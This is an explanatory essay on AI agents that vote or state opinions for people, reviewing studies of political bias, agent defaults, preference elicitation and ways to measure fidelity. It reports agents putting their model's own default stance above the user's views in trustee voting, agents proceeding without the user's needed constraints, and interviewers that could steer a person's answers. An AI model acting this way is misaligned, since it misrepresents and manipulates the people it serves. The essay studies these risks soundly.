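*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined what six models wrote about 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election when the request took no side. GPT's texts were mostly balanced or ambivalent on 77 issues. Grok's texts mostly supported the proposition on 50, and DeepSeek's did on 38. Because the propositions pointed in different political directions, these counts measure how often a model takes a side, not whether it leans left. Even a model that writes balanced texts must pick a side when it has to answer yes or no, and its choice can't be predicted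 from those texts.

Models can err to the right as well. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to recommend a party for each of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. They gave the model only each person's positions on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to that person. They compared its answer with a conventional calculation, which measures the distance between the voter and each party on every issue, gives more weight to the issues the voter cares about, and selects the nearest party.

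The two methods agreed for just under 70 per cent of the voters. But Gemini recommended the right-wing AfD about 1.5 times as often as the calculation did, and it hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two smaller parties. In an earlier study that Atkinson and Saproza describe, GPT-3.5 overestimated support for Die Linke and the Greens when predicting votes in the 2017 German election. The calculation is imperfect, because it depends on how experts place the parties, and people have reasons for their votes beyond three issues. Even so, a general reputation for leaning left would have been a poor predictor of Gemini's recommendations for these voters.

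A Spanish study gave chatbots even less information about the voter. In January 2026, Ferran Lalueza, Cristina Aced and Víctor Gil put 61 questions to five chatbots in four languages. The research has yet to appear in a journal, and the figures here come from *Can AI decide how I vote?*, an account published by the university UOC. A typical question was which party to vote for if the voter's main concern was housing. ChatGPT recommended a party in 43.2 per cent of cases and Grok in 35.8 per cent, while Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity declined to recommend one more than 90 per cent of the time. The Socialist party, PSOE, received the most recommendations on every platform and in every language. Vox, on the far right, was mentioned often but received less than 6 per cent of the explicit recommendations.

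One person who worries about housing may want rent controls, while another may want the government to let developers build more. Both could type the same question, and a chatbot that recommended PSOE to one would have no reason to recommend a different party to the other. The study shows that some chatbots will name a party based on a single concern, and that they tend to name the same party. It can't show how often the recommendation was wrong, because it had no real voters to compare with the answers.

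### Defaults outside politics

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use websites for people. They built copies of six sites, including a shop and a hotel-booking service, and gave the agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk or renting a car. Some instructions included a general value, such as tradition, some included a concrete preference, such as vegan food, and some contained only the task. The researchers tested OpenAI's Operator and agents running on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1.

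In the 55 completed runs without a value or preference, the agents favoured products that were cheap or had good ratings, tendencies the researchers call frugality and conformity. On average, the headphones they bought were at about the 9th percentile of price, the milk at the 28th, and the shoes at the 42nd. These choices weren't necessarily mistakes, since cheap milk is a reasonable guess for a stranger, but a user who cared about sound quality would have got cheap headphones without being asked. Agents often proceed even when they lack such information. In *AM-Bench* (2026), they completed almost as many tasks when the user's constraints were missing or unclear as when they were clear, but far fewer of the results met those constraints.

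Page content also affected the agents, even when they had instructions. When GPT-4o was given a stated value, discount badges and bestseller labels cut its average run from 5.9 steps to 2.6. Agents told to be frugal consistently picked the first headphones with a discount badge, even if comparable ones without a badge cost less, and described the purchase as frugal.

Company ballots have a similar cue, because they usually print the board's recommendation with each proposal. Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't test voting, but an agent with little record of someone's preferences might well follow the board for the same reason it buys the bestseller. It could then justify the vote by citing Maya's opposition to the costly reporting rule, and she would have trouble telling that her record hadn't affected the vote.

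### From predicting a vote to judging interests

The choice between the delegate and trustee rules also affects how much a model's default stance matters. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with a hundred invented American voters. GPT-4o generated their demographics and then wrote a biography for each. One is a 29-year-old Democrat who manages people at a technology firm in San Diego, volunteers at his church, and plays in a football league. The biographies are long but contain few opinions on particular policies, so they give little evidence of the voter's views on most issues.

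In the delegate condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how good the result would be for that person, on a scale from 0 to 100, if the policy passed and if it failed. One version of the trustee prompt asked for separate scores for the short and the long term, which the researchers combined as

*U* = α·*u*<sub>short</sub> + (1 − α)·*u*<sub>long</sub>

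Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the short term. The trustee votes yes if *U* is higher when the policy passes. Another version used scores for six five-year periods and discounted the later ones.

The paper gives Claude's scores for a Republican manager at an arts organisation who looks after her elderly parents. The policy is universal healthcare.

| | Short-term score | Long-term score | *U* at α = 0.8 | *U* at α = 0.2 |
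|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy passes | 55 | 70 | 58 | 67 |
| Policy fails | 75 | 50 | 70 | 55 |
| Trustee's vote | | | No | Yes |

The vote changes at α = 0.5, and her biography doesn't indicate what α should be. The delegate prompt produced a no vote because the model predicted that a fiscal conservative would prefer private insurance. For another Republican, who was in poor health and supporting a family, GPT-4o scored a government pension higher than no pension in both the short and the long term, so the trustee voted yes at every value of α. The delegate prediction was again no.

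When Claude Sonnet voted as a delegate on the contested topics, it agreed with its own default stance 57 per cent of the time. When it voted as a trustee that gave most weight to the long term, agreement rose to 72 per cent. For GPT-4o, agreement rose from 63 to 83 per cent, and for the two smaller models it rose by 13 and 11 points. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent of the invented voters.

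Most of the change came from Republican profiles, whose votes agreed with the models' default stances 19 per cent of the time under the delegate prompt and almost 62 per cent under the long-term trustee prompt. Agreement for Democrats fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent. Bayes' rule suggests that the models relied more on their own assumptions under the trustee prompt because a biography is weaker evidence about what would benefit someone than about how they would vote. Being a Republican, for example, is strong evidence about how someone will vote on a government pension, but weak evidence about whether the pension would make them better off.

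A pull towards the model's default stance can't explain the results for every policy. Claude Sonnet opposed a higher minimum wage by default, yet support for one rose from 64 to 72 per cent in its trustee votes. A higher wage may well have looked good for many of the invented voters. Some models also tended to favour whatever the prompt proposed. All of GPT-4o mini's trustee votes favoured people eating less meat, and 88 per cent also favoured people eating as much meat as they want. The averages include each policy in two opposite wordings, which limits the effect of this tendency. For Claude Sonnet, agreement with the default rose by a similar amount in both wordings.

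The trustee results can also be read more favourably. Trustee votes generally moved towards the expert position on five topics where experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, vaccination, free trade and fluoride in water. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for instance, rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. If experts know which policies work, these shifts look like the better judgment people want from a trustee.

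But on these topics the models' default stances matched the expert consensus. A trustee that reasoned well about each voter's interests would move towards the consensus, and so would one that ignored the voter and fell back on its default. Researchers could only tell these explanations apart on issues where a model's default contradicts the experts. The only candidate in the paper is genetically modified food, but Claude Sonnet answered no both to banning it and to allowing it as safe, so the issue isn't a clear test.

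The experiment also can't show how often the agents got someone wrong, because the voters didn't exist. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the work with real people and asking them whether they would endorse the trustee's reasoning. No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment on newer models, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. The two larger models in the study showed bigger shifts on contested topics than the smaller ones, so greater capability alone may not remove the effect.

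### Agents that write from memory

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name, where agents join discussions for real users who aren't there. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes, which the researchers call its memory. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. It writes a short opinion in the user's name, may propose a statement for the group to adopt, and ranks all the proposed statements. The platform then picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs. Users can edit anything their agents have submitted. They can also send an agent to a particular discussion, and the agent then interviews them about that topic first.

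Low and colleagues compared the opinions that agents wrote from memory with those that followed a topic interview. They measured how alike the opinions in the same discussion were using cosine similarity, which compares lists of numbers representing each text's meaning and equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The 766 opinions from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the 33 that followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions from memory began with "Technical safety governance is", although all but one or so of the agents had substantial notes about their users.

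Agents that users ran outside the platform produced opinions that were just as alike, at 0.747. These agents presumably used a wider range of models, so Low and colleagues doubt that one model's tendencies explain the similarity. They suggest that the opinions reflected the model's prior on the topic rather than the agent's information about its user. The Bayesian account predicts this, because general notes about someone's life are weak evidence of their views on regulating AI. Agents that share a prior will stay close to it until they ask their users about the topic.

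But similarity is only indirect evidence of lost fidelity. If the agents in a discussion swapped opinions, the similarity score would stay the same, even though many users would be misrepresented. A high score may also reflect real agreement among people who joined the same discussion. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who asked for one may already have had stronger or more unusual views. Low and colleagues call diversity an imperfect proxy and never compared the agents' opinions with opinions the users wrote themselves.

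Fuentes-Jofre and Candia did have people's own choices to compare with, and found that the simulated voters varied too little and predicted those choices poorly. They placed real and simulated voters on a two-dimensional map according to the policies they chose. In the main comparisons, the simulated voters' positions had between 0.4 and 10.5 per cent of the variance of the real ones. In the main Chilean test, the models matched the real person's choice only 51 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But variety and accuracy didn't always change together. When the researchers told one model that the ends of a political scale meant extreme left and extreme right, its match rate in Chile rose by about four percentage points, while its simulated voters bunched together even more.

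HABERMOLT relies on users to correct their agents, but few do. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform, 8 had revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, and others may never have looked. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a later post by Low and Duys, argues that people have little reason to check when the outcome won't change anything. It warns that an agent whose user never returns will come to reflect the company that built its model. The same could happen with Maya's pension votes if she never checks them.

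### Why a longer record may not help

On HABERMOLT, opinions from longer profiles were, if anything, slightly more similar to other users' opinions, with a correlation of +0.15 between profile length and similarity. The relationship is weak, and people who write long profiles may resemble each other. But other experiments have also found that extra personal detail can add very little.

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, had seven chat models answer 100 open-ended questions as 20 invented people. One sentence giving the person's occupation produced most of the increase in the variety of opinions. Adding name, age, race, gender and location didn't consistently increase variety, and reduced it on three of the models. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) examined preferences between designs and found that characters with no features made nearly the same choices as detailed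 ones based on real participants.

Detail can also mislead a model. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B predict how Americans had voted in three presidential elections. The profiles gave race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The models were right about 85 per cent of the time, but their estimates of how particular groups had voted were sometimes off by 10 percentage points or more. Removing gender from the profiles cut Claude's largest error for a gender group by 42 per cent, and removing education cut its largest error for an education group by 64 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on individual votes.

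Claude seems to have given gender and education too much weight as evidence (in Bayes' rule, too large a likelihood ratio). A voting agent can therefore start from a sound prior and still misjudge someone's preferences by giving too much weight to their degree. Removing race increased the average group error by more than 40 per cent, so leaving out demographics altogether isn't a solution. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer didn't help either, because the model repeated the same mistake.

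Knowing the person's position on the issue itself helps more. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to predict people's opinions at the end of a study. People's starting opinions were very informative, while demographics and personality traits did not reliably improve the predictions. The models also failed to reproduce the spread of starting opinions when given only demographics, personality traits and each person's familiarity with the topic. One sentence from Maya about emissions reporting would probably help her agent more than another page about her age, job and temperament.

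## How can an agent learn views the person has never stated?

If the agent asks Maya about emissions reporting, she will probably answer, but she may not have held the view she gives before the agent asked. Survey researchers have found that people have no settled opinion on many political questions, and that the way someone asks can help produce the opinion they give.

### Is there a view to find?

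*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, by the political scientist Philip Converse, draws on a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have.

Converse noticed that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third just as accurately as their answers in the second did. If people had been changing their minds between interviews, the second interview should have predicted the third better than the first did. He concluded that, on a given issue, the public divides into people whose opinion stays fixed and people who answer at random. This fitted his data almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing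 and electricity, and somewhat less well for the other questions.

Researchers call the random answers non-attitudes. If 65 per cent of people stay on the same side, Converse's model implies that only 30 per cent have a real opinion. Those 30 per cent all repeat their answer, and half of the other 70 per cent, or 35 per cent of the total, repeat theirs by chance. If Maya is one of the 70 per cent, the delegate rule gives the agent no real opinion to follow, because the vote it would be predicting is random.

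Later researchers doubted that so many people have no opinion at all. Hill (2001) extended Converse's model to include people who change their minds for good reasons, and found that the remaining unstable group was not simply answering at random. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, assume that most people are conflicted on most issues and answer based on whatever comes to mind first. On this account, Maya may care about both openness and cost. She might support the emissions proposal after a question about secretive companies and oppose it after one about paperwork. The agent could then learn a lot about her views, but not much of it from a single yes or no.

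Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, measured how often people change their answers when nothing else has changed. They mostly asked respondents to choose between two options described by several features, asked a few similar questions, and then repeated the first question word for word. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 per cent of respondents gave a different answer moments later. Answers to improved versions of four questions from a national election survey were not significantly more stable than answers to the older versions.

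Much of the instability may come from randomness in how people decide. In one experiment, respondents were told that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and were asked to vote for four separate offices. Voting for A every time gave the best chance of the better result, but about 45 per cent of respondents didn't do so. Some may have split their votes deliberately as a hedge, so these choices weren't necessarily all random.

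An agent can allow for each of these possibilities by letting Maya say that she has no view, asking what she sees on both sides, and repeating an important question later in the interview. But repeating a question won't settle everything, because she may first form her view during the interview. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes preferences as often "constructed—not merely revealed" when someone asks for them. His evidence includes preference reversals, in which two logically equivalent ways of asking produce different answers. For example, a person might choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one she turned down.

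Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people can't know what they want in every situation and must derive specific preferences from more basic values. Maya may have firm values about openness and waste but never have applied them to a supplier's emissions. An interviewer can help her do that, but *Measuring Labile Values* warns that the procedure may itself shape the answers of people without well-formed values, and can push them towards overly extreme judgments.

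### Ways to ask

A fixed questionnaire is cheap to run and, because everyone gets the same questions, lets the agent compare Maya's answers with other members'. It also encourages people to answer whether or not they have a view. *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences* (Cobb and Nance, 2011) found that surveys which don't screen out non-attitudes greatly exaggerate how many people have meaningful preferences about trade, and that changing how opinion was measured could turn a plurality into a majority. If Maya ticks "yes" on such a form, her agent can't tell whether she holds that view or guessed.

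The thirty students in Free Systems' Stanford class invented their own ways to teach their agents their views, instead of answering yes or no to one proposal after another. One student began with a paragraph about labour, gender and inequality, then answered about twenty questions. She noticed that most of them covered topics she had already described, so she asked the agent for ten rapid questions that it expected her to find hard. It asked about gun control and healthcare, where it had no information about her views.

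An adaptive interview like this can focus a person's time on the gaps in the record. But the interviewer chooses what the person thinks about next, and if Zaller and Feldman are right, that choice can affect the person's answer. Another student let Claude choose all the questions. After ten of them, he asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on matters they hadn't discussed. Its questions had clustered on a few topics, so some of its inferences were narrow. It also told him that he wanted transparency and didn't want to restrict anything. He had never put it that way, but thought it exactly right. He may have held this view all along, or he may have adopted Claude's neat summary when he read it, and his agreement doesn't show which.

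A third student asked Claude to argue with him. He answered only a few questions, defended his answers against its objections, and corrected the summaries it wrote. Debate can reveal a person's reasons and which views he will give up under pressure. It can also change those views. A language model can object to almost anything, and a student who can't think of a reply may concede a point he would have kept after a day's thought.

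Written principles let the agent apply each answer to more cases. One student answered only five questions, but for each he set out a framework for similar cases, the evidence the agent should consult, and the exceptions. His framework for emissions also applied to pollution and deforestation, but not to environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues, which he wanted the agent to treat separately. Such distinctions are hard to apply. Maya's proposal, a shareholder request for emissions figures, concerns both emissions and ESG. Principles can also lead the agent to cast votes that the person would reject if she saw the proposal.

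An agent can infer a person's views from their past choices, without an interview. One student had Claude read the newsletters she follows and write a statement of her values from them. This takes little effort, but people also read writers they disagree with, so a newsletter's position on company pay may not be its reader's. Past votes are more relevant, but they also reflect the circumstances in which someone cast them. If Maya once followed a board's recommendation because she was in a hurry, her agent could mistake that for trust in boards.

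### Two perfect scores

The class then tested the agents. A week earlier, the students had voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing their answers would be used to score an agent. Each agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with the student's interview responses copied word for word into its prompt. On average, the agents' votes matched the students' earlier answers 62 per cent of the time. Two agents matched all ten. They belonged to the student who had asked for hard questions and the one who had asked for a debate.

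Free Systems puts the odds of two perfect scores by coin-flipping at about 1 in 4,600, and suggests that pressing on difficult questions is probably a good way to train such agents. An agent that flips a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten votes right. If *q* is the chance that one agent gets a perfect score and there are *n* agents, the chance of at least two perfect scores is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> − *nq*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

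With *q* = 1/1,024, this gives 1 in 4,600 for 22 agents. For all thirty students it would be about 1 in 2,450.

Coin-flipping is too low a baseline for choosing an interview method, because the agents as a group already did better than that. If every agent had a 62 per cent chance of predicting each vote correctly, *q* would be 0.62<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 119. Some students are surely easier to predict than others. If agents had a 74 per cent chance on each vote for half the students and a 50 per cent chance for the rest, the average would still be 62 per cent, but perfect scores would be much more common.

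| Chance of matching each vote | Two or more perfect scores, 22 agents | Two or more perfect scores, 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every student | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 62% for every student | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 74% for half the students, 50% for the rest | 10% | 17% |

The last row doesn't depend on how the students trained their agents, because two students with clear and consistent opinions could have produced the perfect scores with any reasonable method. Free Systems also doesn't report the scores of the other three students whose methods it describes, or how many others asked for hard questions or a debate and got ordinary results. The two successful interviews had little in common, since one covered many topics and the other only a few.

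Randomly assigning students to methods would give a better answer. With ten votes per student, a study would need nearly 40 students per method to have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, even if all the students were equally predictable. It would also need to test agents that vote without any profile of the student, because 62 per cent means little without that baseline.

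An agent whose interview revealed which way each student leaned on every proposal would still match between 77 and 87 per cent of their votes, if the students changed their answers as often as Jenke and King's respondents did. The figure is 77 per cent if a minority answers at random and everyone else never changes their answers, and 87 per cent if everyone is equally likely to change theirs. Even at 87 per cent, the agent would match all ten votes only about a quarter of the time.

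### Descriptions against choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared how well AI agents can learn people's preferences from their choices and from their written instructions. They asked 267 American adults to choose between lotteries in 13 pairs, and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. People could look back at their choices while writing. Later they chose between the lotteries in 13 new pairs, without being told that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents'. One of the choices, made either by them or by an agent, could determine their bonus, so everyone had a reason to take care.

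Ellis and Huang ran two Claude Opus 4.5 agents for each person, one with only the person's earlier choices and one with only the written instructions. The agent with the choices matched 74 per cent of the person's new choices, and the one with the instructions matched 71 per cent. An agent with no information about the person matched 65 per cent. Two earlier choices from the harder pairs were as useful as the written instructions. Two from the easy pairs raised the match rate only to 68 per cent, because nearly everyone answers those pairs the same way.

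Written instructions could capture the information in people's choices, but people had trouble writing them. When Claude wrote instructions from someone's 13 choices, an agent using them matched the person's choice 73 per cent of the time. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. People often wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote far more about "expected value", the average payment a lottery would give if someone played it many times. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than people's own, so a model won't always write better instructions than the person would.

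Choices worked better than instructions for 46 per cent of people, and instructions worked better for 28 per cent, with a tie for the rest. The advantage of choices was larger for people who departed more often from standard economic theory, for instance by preferring a certain prize to a gamble but switching to the gamble when the chance of winning each fell by the same factor. People may find such preferences harder to describe than to act on.

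Ellis and Huang also asked each person which of the two agents should choose for them. Where one agent did better than the other, 56 per cent picked the better one, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from guessing (p = 0.133). The comparison included fewer than 200 people, so people may still have some modest skill at choosing the better agent. Most people chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. If a fund let Maya choose between writing a profile and sharing her past votes, it couldn't assume that she would pick the method that represents her better.

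Observed choices are a better guide in the experiment than they would be for a company ballot, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. An agent may learn nothing about Maya's view of emissions from her vote on executive pay. The lotteries also all paid in money, with stated probabilities. The closest thing to an observed choice in Maya's record is her opposition to the costly reporting rule, which is ambiguous.

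When a person's statements conflict with their past choices, the agent's vote may depend on which model it runs on. Ellis and Huang gave agents both a person's instructions and their choices, and looked at cases where the instructions alone led to a different prediction from the choices alone. Claude followed the instructions in 67 per cent of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49 per cent. Maya says she favours transparency, but she once voted against a reporting rule. On that evidence, an agent running on Claude would be more likely than one running on GPT-5.4 to go by what she said.

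### Helping someone form a view

Past choices and written instructions don't help much if Maya doesn't know what the emissions proposal involves. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin argue in *Beyond expert users* (2026) that agents should then teach people enough to form a preference. Their model of a shopper, CoPref, sorts a product's features by what the shopper needs before she can say what she wants. For some features, such as price, she only needs to be asked. For others she needs to see examples, and for a third group she needs a technical explanation, as when she must choose between two fabrics she has never heard of. In CoPref, the shopper forms a preference about a feature only after the agent has mentioned it in a suitable way.

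Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features. For each feature, participants could answer, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. People stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation. One person could answer a question about a feature without help while another needed an explanation of the same feature, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of difficult topics.

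The researchers then built a test called CoShop, in which agents talk to simulated shoppers about clothes, films or books. Each shopper has a target item, taken from a real customer's history, but starts out aware of only some of the features that matter. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent recommends five items and the shopper picks one. None of the five models led the shopper to the target item more than 56 per cent of the time in any domain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 per cent when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6 per cent when it had to develop them in conversation.

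The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none offered technical explanations, although their instructions included a summary of the theory. Access to the shoppers' past ratings hardly helped, but replacing the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's average success from 36 to 46 per cent.

*ACCORD* (2026) found a similar weakness using simulated users who shopped or booked travel. Some of their preferences emerged only when the agent mentioned a relevant fact, such as a feature of a running shoe that the user hadn't known about, and could not be drawn out by asking directly. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied about 80 per cent of the firm preferences that users had left unsaid, but only 23 per cent of those that depended on new information. Prompting the models to consider their uncertainty about the user did not consistently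 help. Newer models may do better at both tests.

The agent would have to explain to Maya what suppliers' emissions figures cover, what they cost to collect, and how investors use them. That should bring her answer closer to her informed preference.

But CoPref leaves out the main danger of this approach, which is that an explanation might talk people into something they don't want. Each simulated shopper has a correct item from the start and forms only preferences that fit it, so an explanation can bring her closer to what she wants but can't lead her away from it. CoPref also assumes that she never revises a preference. The sweater study used real people, but it counted an explanation as successful whenever someone then stated a preference, whatever that preference was, so a slanted explanation could have passed as easily as a fair one.

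### When help becomes influence

If Maya had no view on a proposal before an agent explained it and has one afterwards, the explanation helped cause that view, which is what she wanted. The worry is that her view might depend on something irrelevant to the proposal and to her values, such as the model's default stance or the interests of the company that runs it. An interviewer can sway her in this way without saying anything false, for instance by following up only on answers that suggest she would vote yes.

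Comparing Maya's answers before and after the interview wouldn't show whether this had happened. Her answer might have changed because she learned something, because the agent steered her, or because answers vary anyway. The 23 per cent who changed their answers in Jenke and King's surveys had received no explanation.

An experiment could separate these causes by changing the interviewer while keeping the facts the same. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of two interviewers, with opposite default stances on the proposal but the same fact sheet and the same instruction to be neutral. They would then measure

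influence = P(yes | interviewer that favours yes) − P(yes | interviewer that favours no).

If the interviews only help people apply their own values, the two groups should vote yes equally often, apart from chance. Random changes of mind should largely cancel out within each group, but consistent pressure from an interviewer would not. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take about 400 people per group. On climate policy, researchers might struggle to find two models with opposite stances, and if both interviewers leaned the same way, the groups would vote alike however much the interviewers influenced them. A third group should therefore read the fact sheet and vote without an interview. If both interviewed groups voted yes more often than this group, the interviews would be having an effect beyond that of the fact sheet, but researchers would still have to check whether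 the cause was better understanding or pressure.

The timing of the principal's own vote also matters when testing an agent's predictions. If the agent interviews Maya before she votes, it could talk her into voting yes, and its prediction would then match her vote. The Stanford class avoided this by collecting the students' votes a week before the interviews. But under that design, a student who learned something from the interview and changed her mind would count as an error for her agent. The HABERMOLT comparison found that opinions varied more after topic interviews, but it has no earlier answers to compare with, so it can't show whether the interviews uncovered those differences or created them.

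A voting agent could record Maya's answer before and after it explains a proposal, with "I don't know" as one of the choices, and save its explanation with her answers. If she changed from "I don't know" to yes, she or an auditor could read what the agent had told her. The record would help prevent anyone from mistaking a view she formed during the interview for one she already held, though it would not prove that the agent had influenced her.

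## How can fidelity to a person's preferences be judged?

Suppose Maya votes on all ten proposals before her agent does, and doesn't show it her answers. Their ballots match on eight proposals. She and the agent each voted yes six times.

| | Maya votes yes | Maya votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Agent votes yes | 5 | 1 |
| Agent votes no | 1 | 3 |

Fidelity is how well the agent's votes represent her, and any figure for it depends on the standard used. The simplest standard is the match rate, the share of questions on which the agent votes as she does. Here it is 80 per cent. A fund could explain that number to its members in one sentence, but a very good agent and a nearly useless one can both score 80 per cent.

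The match rate also presupposes the delegate rule. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues point out that researchers who test a model against people's expressed preferences are already judging it as a delegate. An agent that follows the trustee rule sometimes votes against Maya's opinion on purpose, and each of those votes counts as an error in the match rate. Judging a trustee would require knowing which result was better for her, and for most proposals nobody ever sees what would have happened if the vote had gone the other way.

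### What eight out of ten is worth

Ten votes are too few to estimate a match rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Maya's agent runs from about 49 to 94 per cent, so its true match rate could be close to the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. A coin would match at least eight of her ten votes about 5 per cent of the time. With 80 matches out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 71 and 87 per cent, but it would apply to the next hundred proposals only if they resembled the last hundred.

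Some agreement also comes from both of them voting yes often. If their votes had nothing to do with each other, they would both say yes on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of proposals and both say no on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent, which makes 52 per cent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, removes this part:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

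The agent's agreement with Maya is therefore 58 per cent of the way from chance to perfect. The same match rate could mean much less on a ballot full of routine items. If Maya and the agent each voted yes on nine of the ten proposals and agreed on eight, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be slightly negative.

Beating chance is still a weak test. A fund could skip the agent and always cast Maya's vote with the majority of its members, which requires no record of her. If she sides with the majority on seven proposals, her agent has beaten this rule by one vote, but if she sides with it on nine, the agent has done worse than the rule. In the Chilean data described earlier, the popularity rule did beat the language models.

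The most revealing test of an agent's fidelity to Maya's preferences is how it votes on proposals where she differs from the majority. Suppose she differs on three out of ten. One agent might match her on only one of those three but on all seven of the others, while a second matches her on all three and on five of the others. Both agents score eight out of ten, but the first missed two of her three dissenting votes and so looks much like an agent that never read her record.

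A fund with many members can check directly whether its agents tell those members apart. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) evaluates digital twins, models of particular people that researchers build from their survey answers, and reports two correlations alongside accuracy. The item-level correlation measures how well the twins reproduce the differences between people on one question. The participant-profile correlation measures how well a twin reproduces one person's pattern of answers across questions. If some proposals are popular with everyone, a twin of the average member would do well on the profile correlation for almost anybody. The item-level correlation is therefore the better guide for this check.

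### Maya's own inconsistency

Maya might not match her own ballot if she filled it in again. If the agent matches 80 per cent of her answers and she repeats 90 per cent of them herself, researchers would divide the first figure by the second and report a normalised accuracy of 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), normalisation raised the accuracy of digital twins from a dataset with more than 500 answers per person from 71.7 to about 87.7 per cent. The same twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers looked for, so a high normalised score doesn't mean that a twin behaves like the person in other respects.

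It is reasonable not to blame an agent for Maya's inconsistency, but an agent might still match more than 90 per cent of her votes. Suppose she has a leaning on every proposal and occasionally votes against it by accident. To repeat herself 90 per cent of the time, she must follow her leaning about 95 per cent of the time. An agent that knew all her leanings would match 95 per cent of her votes and get a normalised accuracy of 1.05.

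Normalisation also inflates the scores of agents whose principals have no settled views. Someone who answers yes or no at random repeats her answers half the time, and an agent that votes at random matches half of them, so its normalised accuracy is a perfect 1. A fund that publishes normalised accuracy should therefore also publish the raw match rate and the repeat rate.

### How sure, how much and why

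An agent can also report how confident it is in each vote. It is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the votes it gives 80 per cent confidence match the person's own. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where a match counts as 1 and a miss as 0. Lower scores are better. Here are three agents that all match the same eight of Maya's votes.

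| Agent | Confidence in the eight matches | Confidence in the two misses | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 95% | 0.18 |
| Discriminating | 90% | 55% | 0.07 |

The discriminating agent is the most useful, because its low confidence shows which two votes Maya should have checked. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. If 40 per cent of members support a proposal, an agent that reports a 40 per cent chance of a yes for every member is perfectly calibrated across the fund, even though its reports don't distinguish the members who support the proposal from those who don't.

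A count of matches can also stay steady while a model loses much of its information about what people want. Reward models learn to score AI replies from people's choices between them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of those choices before training two such models. Reversing 10 per cent cut accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but in the smaller model, reversing about 16 per cent halved the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies.

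The match rate gives every proposal the same weight, though Maya may care a lot about two and hardly at all about the rest. She could divide 100 points among the ten proposals, and the fund could then calculate

weighted match rate = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>m<sub>k</sub>* / Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>*,

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the number of points she gave proposal *k*, and *m<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the agent matched her vote and 0 if it didn't. If the agent's two misses were on proposals worth 30 and 20 points, its score drops from 80 to 50 per cent. If they were worth 2 points each, it rises to 96.

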